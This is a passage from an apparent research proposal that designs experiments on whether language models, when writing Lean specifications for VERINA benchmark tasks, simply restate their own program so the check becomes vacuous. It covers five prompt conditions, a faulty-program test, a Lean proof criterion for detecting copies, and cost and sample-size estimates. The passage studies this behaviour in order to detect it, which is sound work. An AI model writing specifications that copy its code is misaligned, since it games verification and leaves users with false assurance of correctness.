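3. in the same answer as the program
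4. with the correct reference program in view
5. with a faulty program in view

The instructions would otherwise be the same, and neither they nor any worked examples would suggest what a specification should look like. The faulty programs could be models' own failed attempts, such as o4-mini's program for finding the next larger number. For the other tasks, the experimenters could alter the reference program until it fails a test.

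In the fifth condition, the experimenters would run the specification on an input where the faulty program goes wrong. If the specification accepts the faulty output and rejects the correct one, it matches the program rather than the description. Specifications from the second condition, which were written without seeing the faulty program, would show how often this happens by chance.

The other conditions need a criterion based on form. A specification could count as a restatement if Lean can prove, with almost no work, that it only sets the result equal to the program's output:

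```lean
example (x : Input) (y : Output) (h : pre x) :
    post x y ↔ y = program x := by
  simp [post, program]
```

As in the copying test, the proof must not use induction or new lemmas. In VERINA's list task, the recursive program and the filter would correctly not count as copies of each other.

This criterion would miss a recursive program that the model copied under a new name, because proving two separately defined recursive functions equal usually requires induction. The experimenters should also compare the definitions after giving them the same names. To catch looser copies, two people could label a random sample without knowing which condition each specification came from.

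The criterion would also count some reasonable specifications. The natural specification for adding two integers sets the result equal to x + y, and so does the natural program. Silva and colleagues' dataset has a similar case, a method that squares every element of an array, where the specification and the program both set each output element to the input element multiplied by itself. The second condition again provides the baseline, because its specifications and programs can match only by coincidence or habit. If more specifications match when the model has seen the program, the difference measures copying. A higher rate in the first condition than in the second would have a different cause, since in the first condition the specification comes first and the program follows it.

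With five attempts per task, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments, this makes 4,725 specifications for each model. The cost would be modest, since their whole evaluation of o3 cost about $122. If a model attempted each of the 189 tasks once and never restated its code, its true rate of restatement on such tasks would probably be below 1.6%. If it restated its code on 5% of them, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points.

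The experimenters could also add a sentence to the prompt in half of the runs, asking the model to state properties of the output rather than compute it. If that lowered the rate to the baseline, benchmark authors would have a remedy that takes almost no effort and needs no reference specification.
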